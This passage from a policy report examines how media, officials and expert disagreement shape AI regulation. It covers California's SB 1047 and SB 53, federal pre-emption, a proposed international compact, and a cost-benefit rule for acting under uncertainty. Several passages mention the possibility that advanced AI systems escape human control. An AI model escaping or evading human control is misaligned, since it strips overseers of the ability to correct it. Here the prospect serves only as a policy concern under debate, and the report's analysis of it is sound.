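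People who used the hashtag #AI were also probably more interested in technology than most voters. In his earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, Schiff (2022) described the early American policy agenda on AI as still driven mainly by experts.

*Bottom Up?*, a larger study of state politics, analysed more than 122 million Twitter messages from 2018 and 2021 and found a smaller role for the media. State legislators paid more attention to issues that their constituents and members of Congress were discussing, and politically engaged partisans in their own states had a stronger influence, according to CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025). Regional media had a more moderate effect, according to PoliSciData. The study was not specifically about AI, and it can't separate all the routes of influence, because constituents and members of Congress may themselves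 have been reacting to the news.

### What officials say they believe

The most useful survey for judging whether policymakers' views changed covers local officials in the United States. Hatz and colleagues asked 524 of them about AI in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release and the pause letter.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be regulated | 56% | 74% |
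| AI should be regulated (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| AI should be regulated (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

With about 500 people in each round, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 6 points in the full sample. Officials' views became more negative at about the same time as the public's, and the cause is just as hard to isolate.

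Local officials most often expected immediate dangers from AI, a pattern that resembles news coverage. Eighty-three percent expected AI to increase surveillance, and 69 percent expected more misinformation. Fifty-two percent did not feel informed enough to make decisions about AI, while 30 percent did. Officials who feel uninformed may be especially open to whoever explains the subject to them first.

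State legislators in both parties were also worried about AI before ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022, and 65 percent thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait. Seventy-three percent considered its social and ethical risks a major concern, while the rest chose the view that those risks would not be too difficult to address. Legislators interested in AI may have been more likely to answer the survey.

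The same legislators ranked seven groups, including the media, by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics second on average. These rankings measure whose advice legislators value, which may differ from whose advice reaches them. A legislator who remembers a professor's warning may have read it in a newspaper. Legislators who rely on companies for advice may also encounter those companies' views in the news, because journalists rely heavily on companies as sources.

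Both surveys are now more than three years old, so they don't cover how legislators reacted to the Hugging Face break-in or to the public quarrels between AI companies in 2026. Some politicians may have been waiting for better information about voters. Before the 2026 midterms, a speaker in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* predicted that members of Congress would look at polls after the vote to see how much people had cared about AI, and would then feel they had to act in 2027.

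### When officials supply the frame

In a speech at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". He cited the *International AI Safety Report*, written by a panel led by Yoshua Bengio, for the warning that danger might come from AI models themselves and not only from people who misuse them. The speech clearly shows that the report reached Kyle, or at least his speechwriter, and supplied part of his argument, whether or not it changed his mind.

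García Martínez now quotes Kyle's speech when she briefs other parliamentarians, as proof that the government takes the danger seriously. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, a member of the Lords similarly quoted a public warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, about possible future risks from autonomous AI systems that escape human control. The member asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI safe.

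Officials also give journalists new frames. In an interview with the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford, Vice President Vance said there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) put the phrase in its headline and contrasted his tone with the administration's support for deregulation and data centres. A year earlier, Vance had discussed *AI 2027*, which he had read, on another podcast. In the Crawford interview he offered his own frame. He described AI as a spiritual problem, which suggests quite different remedies from describing it as a race with China.

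Former officials also write for the public. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former British defence secretary argued for a ban on superintelligence and began by recalling that he once considered nuclear war the greatest threat to humanity. Readers may find that comparison more convincing from someone who was responsible for nuclear weapons than from a campaigner.

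Schiff's figures are also consistent with influence in this direction. The *Times* published 8.5 percent more articles about AI in weeks when Congress was unusually active on the subject, though this is another same-week correlation. Because officials and journalists quote each other, a legislator can easily overestimate how many people have reached the same conclusion independently. For example, someone who reads about loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*, then in Kyle's speech and then in an article about the speech has read the same assessment three times.

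## Does visible expert disagreement slow government action on AI?

Public disagreement among experts probably delays costly, binding rules on AI, but it doesn't stop governments from acting. In 2024, leading AI scientists disagreed publicly over a California safety bill, and the governor vetoed it. A year later he signed a narrower law, although the scientists still disagreed about how dangerous AI was. The evidence comes from a few individual cases because no published study appears to separate the effect of expert disagreement from other causes of delay, such as lobbying and the cost of the proposed rules.

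### How disagreement could delay action or prompt it

A legislator who hears respected scientists contradict each other may decide that nobody knows enough to write a good law. In experiments on environmental policy, dissent among scientists also lowered public support, so the legislator may feel less pressure from voters. Someone who opposes a bill because a large local employer opposes it can quote a famous scientist instead of the employer. Disagreement can also divide people who want regulation. Those who fear extinction and those who fear biased algorithms may refuse to back each other's proposals.

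But a quarrel between famous scientists also attracts news coverage, which makes an issue seem more important. An official who can't tell which scientist is right may prefer to take precautions. Commissioning an expert assessment is a quick and cheap way to respond, and few people object to it.

If disagreement mainly causes delay, bills should tend to fail when prominent experts oppose them, officials should cite scientific doubt as their reason, and laws should pass once experts disagree less. If it mainly prompts action, disputes should lead to hearings, expert panels and reporting rules even while experts still disagree. It might also do both, as when a government commissions a report because experts disagree and then postpones a law until the report is ready.

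### California's vetoed bill

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure.

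Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. In an August letter with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, they called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that it would hurt universities, small developers and open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI research team Google Brain, thought governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. He compared AI models to electric motors, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also feared the bill would harm open-source AI and dismissed the existential risk that motivated it as an illusion.

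Only LeCun's objection was largely about how dangerous AI is. Li and Ng mainly disputed what the bill would cost and whether it would work, and someone who agreed with Hinton about the danger could have accepted their arguments. Some opponents also had commercial interests. Meta gave away its models, and Li had recently founded an AI company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

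Politicians did use the disagreement to justify opposing SB 1047. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and cited Li in support. But the legislature passed it by wide margins that August, after Wiener had dropped a proposed new agency and limited the state's power to sue before any harm occurred. Visible disagreement was not enough to stop the bill in the legislature.

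Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, which could give people a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He did not say that the danger was too uncertain to act on.

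Those reasons resemble Ng's argument about uses much more than LeCun's about risk. But politicians don't always give their main reason in a veto message. Newsom also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month he had said he worried that the bill would have a chilling effect on open-source developers. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The disagreement among scientists may have made the veto easier to defend, but the companies' opposition could have led to it on its own.

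### The expert group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop new rules. Li led the resulting group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. It did not try to settle how likely a catastrophe was, but wrote that doing nothing would be extremely harmful if the warnings of the most extreme risks were right, which it was uncertain about.

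Wiener then expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to include several of these recommendations. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Who has it | Developers of models above the cost and computing thresholds | Developers above the same computing threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
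| Shutdown | Must be able to shut a model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

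SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $10 million even for the cheapest model it covered, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The main duties differ even more. A court could have ruled a developer's precautions inadequate under SB 1047, whereas SB 53 largely leaves developers to write their own precautions and lets the state penalise them for breaking their promises or misleading the public.

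SB 53's narrower content is the most convincing explanation for the different outcome. Democrats controlled the legislature in both years and the same governor made both decisions, so a change in party control can't explain it. Experts still disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was, but SB 53 avoided much of that dispute because people who disagree about the danger can still agree that companies should disclose what they know. The bill also faced less industry opposition, and Anthropic endorsed it.

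The expert group is consistent with the idea that disagreement leads governments to commission assessments. It may also have helped Newsom politically by letting him sign a law based on advice from one of the first bill's best-known critics. The two bills alone can't show whether he would have signed SB 53 without the group, or whether he would have signed it in 2024.

Supporters of SB 1047 lost a year, and they also lost the audits and the duty of care, which SB 53 left out. Other states adopted the narrower approach. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

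### The fight over state laws

The longest-running dispute in Washington has been over pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach similar limits to a defence bill failed that December. President Trump then directed the Justice Department, by executive order, to challenge state AI laws in court.

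Congress moved towards combining pre-emption with federal safety rules in 2026. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk under a single national standard. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists Trahan among its original cosponsors. By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington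 block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would also have overridden state laws.

These proposals became more demanding within about three months, though experts still disagreed about the danger. The July break-in at Hugging Face may be one reason. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that regulation might take time. Later that month, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs.

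In early December, a federal standard was still a possibility. Democrats are due to control both houses of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring such a standard and tougher oversight. Trump could veto a bill.

The fight over pre-emption is mostly about who should regulate AI and how strictly. Two experts who agree that the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent could still disagree about whether California should be allowed to set rules for the country's AI companies. A federal law could also weaken people's current protections if Congress replaced strong state rules with weak national ones.

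### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact, which Britain will pursue while it leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles:

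- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can intervene.
- Developers disclose what they know about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham treated scientific uncertainty about AI as a reason to start negotiating, as the precautionary account predicts. In the transcript published in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he read from a letter by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute said it was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. It also told him that current safety methods had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,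 calls for global action* (2026).

The prime minister had other reasons too. He said that more AI-assisted cyberattacks had been reported in November than in the previous six months combined, and that AI had probably helped attackers hit Britain's welfare department. He had also spoken to the heads of AI companies and said that even they were becoming worried. A prime minister who hears the same warning from his advisers and the industry may not see much disagreement.

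The Compact is still a proposal. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. The Manchester summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. Slow negotiations over Burnham's proposal could therefore delay binding rules in Britain.

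The United States is the most obvious obstacle. According to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026), a White House official said in September that the US would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Burnham's four principles may be compatible with that position, since they don't necessarily require a new body. But independent checks accomplish little unless somebody has the authority to carry them out.

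### Ozone and climate

Governments have agreed to limit a danger while scientists still disagreed about its cause. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others suspected air movements or changes in the sun. They still disagreed on 16 September 1987, when governments signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs within about a decade. Two weeks later, scientists announced strong evidence from aircraft measurements that chlorine from CFCs was causing the hole.

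The negotiators also planned for the possibility that they were wrong by requiring experts to review the evidence at least every four years and making the limits easy to tighten. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out the main CFCs altogether.

Climate change is the usual example of doubt causing delay. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how a small group of scientists, often working with industry-funded organisations, challenged well-established findings on tobacco, ozone and climate. A 1998 plan drafted for the American Petroleum Institute defined victory partly as ordinary citizens recognising the uncertainties in climate science. The plan was clearly based on the belief that visible doubt would weaken support for limits on emissions.

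Economic concerns, as well as doubt about the science, stood in the way of a climate treaty. In July 1997, American senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the economy. John Kerry voted with the others, although he accepted the science and wanted a treaty. Fossil fuels powered most of the world economy, whereas CFCs came from a small number of producers. The largest, DuPont, began supporting international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. Even if scientists had agreed as much about climate change as about ozone depletion, limits on CFCs would have been much easier to negotiate than limits on fossil fuels.

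AI has something in common with each. Only a few companies can train the most capable models, which should make limits easier to check, as it did for CFCs. But nobody has a substitute for advanced AI, and companies and governments expect enormous profits and military advantages from it. The disagreement also differs from the one over climate. Scientists such as Li and Hinton disagree sincerely, so opponents of regulation can give one side more publicity without needing to manufacture doubt.

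### What else slows AI laws?

The effects of expert disagreement are hard to separate from those of lobbying, because strict bills attract both. The research group OpenSecrets counted more than 450 organisations that lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. In August 2025, AI investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. These figures measure how much the industry cares about AI laws, but not how many laws it stopped. Lobbying and disagreement may also reinforce each other, because a lobbyist may persuade more politicians by quoting an independent scientist.

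Before most of the public had heard scientists argue about extinction, party control was already linked to whether states adopted AI laws. In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) studied bills from 2018 to 2022. States controlled by Democrats were more likely to adopt AI laws, and states were less likely to adopt them when unemployment and inflation were rising. Across more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support bills that protected consumers from AI, but the parties did not clearly divide on bills meant to promote economic development. These findings are correlations, and the votes came from only 32 roll calls, but they show that AI laws can face economic and partisan obstacles without public disagreement among scientists.

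Rivalry with China gives politicians a reason to delay even if they accept the danger. A president who believed AI had a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe might still refuse to slow American companies if he expected Chinese companies to carry on. The News International's *US pushes ‘hands-off’ AI regulation at G20 amid China rivalry* (2026) links the American position at the G20 to this competition, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving further apart. Rivalry better explains resistance to a pause or international limits than resistance to incident reporting, which hardly slows developers.

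Researchers could measure the effect of disagreement directly by sending legislators the same description of an AI bill, telling some that several scientists supported it and others that the same number were split. Schiff and Schiff's experiment with state legislative offices shows that such a study is practical, though interest or stated support would be easier to measure than votes.

### When should disagreement delay action?

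A simple rule for deciding whether to act under uncertainty compares the cost of acting with the loss it would probably prevent. If an action costs C and would prevent a loss L that has probability p, a government should act when:

p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives p > C/L, so acting is worthwhile when the probability of disaster is greater than the cost of acting as a share of the possible loss. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a $1 trillion AI disaster at 1 percent and another puts it at 20 percent. The table applies the rule to three imaginary policies that would each prevent the disaster.

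| Policy | Cost | C/L | Expert at 1% | Expert at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $1 billion | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| Strict limits on training | $50 billion | 5% | Don't act | Act |
| A long halt | $300 billion | 30% | Don't act | Don't act |

The experts disagree about the policy only when C/L falls between their two estimates. In this example, it falls outside that range, so their disagreement over whether the probability is 1 or 20 percent gives a legislator no reason to delay the reporting rule.

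The rule is less reassuring if the policy might not work. If incident reporting would prevent only one such disaster in twenty, its expected benefit is $0.5 billion for the first expert and $10 billion for the second. The first expert should now oppose it, because the benefit is less than the $1 billion cost. Legislators considering a bill like SB 1047 need to know how dangerous experts think AI is, how well they think the bill would work, and what it would cost. News reports that quote only experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe leave out the last two.

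In the June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, *Nature*'s editors called stories about existential risk fearmongering and wanted serious discussion of actual risks. They also repeated the charge that such stories serve technology companies' interests.

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), published in *Royal Society Open Science*. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. The burden of proof is therefore heavier for those who want to set the danger aside, who need to be extremely confident because being wrong could be disastrous. Price thinks the editors of *Nature* could not have had enough expertise to be that confident, since many leading AI scientists were worried.

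Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. For AI, he suggests a much stricter standard, based on commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper limit for a technology that could threaten humanity.

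Price answers two objections. One is that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases. He replies that decision-makers often have to rely on rough expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. The other is that any disaster, however far-fetched, could justify almost any precaution if it were bad enough. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price accepts that this objection is reasonable in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are far from tiny.

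This is a good argument for investigating the danger, and the *Nature* editors' claim about who benefits from the warnings doesn't rebut it. The argument is less useful for deciding which laws to pass, because slowing AI could delay new medicines or leave a less careful country in the lead. If some of those outcomes could also be catastrophic, the low bar applies to them too, and a government has to compare the dangers on both sides. Price also thinks the same institutions should deal with both this danger and immediate harms.

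The case for waiting is that governments may soon know more. A law passed now may target the wrong danger, and laws are often difficult to repeal. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, the loss would be 100, and removing the danger would cost 5. The simple rule favours acting, because 10 percent of 100 is 10. But suppose a year of research would show for certain whether the danger is real. A government that waited would then pay for protection only if it needed it, though the disaster might happen first. If a real danger has a 20 percent chance of causing the disaster within that year, the expected cost of waiting is:

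0.1 × (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5) = 2.4

Waiting is cheaper than paying 5 immediately. If the chance within the year is 50 percent, the expected cost of waiting rises to 5.25, so acting now is slightly better.

This argument works only if waiting produces better evidence. The companies that build advanced AI hold much of the evidence about it and may not publish it. Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about the company's use of AI. Rules on disclosure and incident reporting therefore make sense even to someone who wants to wait before imposing stricter limits. Fast progress in AI also weakens the case for waiting, because a disaster could come sooner and researchers have less time to study each model before companies replace it.

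### Stating disagreement more usefully

The *International AI Safety Report* is the most ambitious attempt to tell governments what AI experts agree and disagree about. Bengio leads the report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Both editions review the evidence on AI's abilities, risks and safeguards but do not recommend particular policies.

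The first edition handled loss of control much better than a typical news story about feuding scientists. It reported broad agreement that AI systems at the time could not escape human control. Experts disagreed widely about whether later systems could, and some thought the likelihood was modest but the harm severe enough to deserve attention. A minister could learn from this that the dispute was about future systems and that an unlikely risk could still need attention. The report also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may adopt unnecessary or ineffective rules if they act early, or be unprepared if they wait for proof.

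The report is less useful for applying the cost rule. A minister who reads that opinions vary greatly can't tell whether most experts' estimates are nearer 1 percent or 20 percent, or whether their disagreement affects a particular bill. The authors could publish the range of estimates for several precisely defined outcomes, with the main reasons for the high and low ones, since a single number would be misleading. They could also say what evidence would change experts' minds, which would help a government decide whether it was likely to learn anything by waiting a year.

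Bengio's role may also limit the report's influence. He publicly supported SB 1047, so opponents of regulation could dismiss the report as his opinion, even though its many contributors hold different views. More importantly, governments don't have to do anything when a new edition appears. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed in advance to reconsider their limits based on regular expert reviews. An AI agreement such as the Manchester Compact could include a similar commitment, starting with modest reporting rules and setting a fixed date to decide whether to tighten them.
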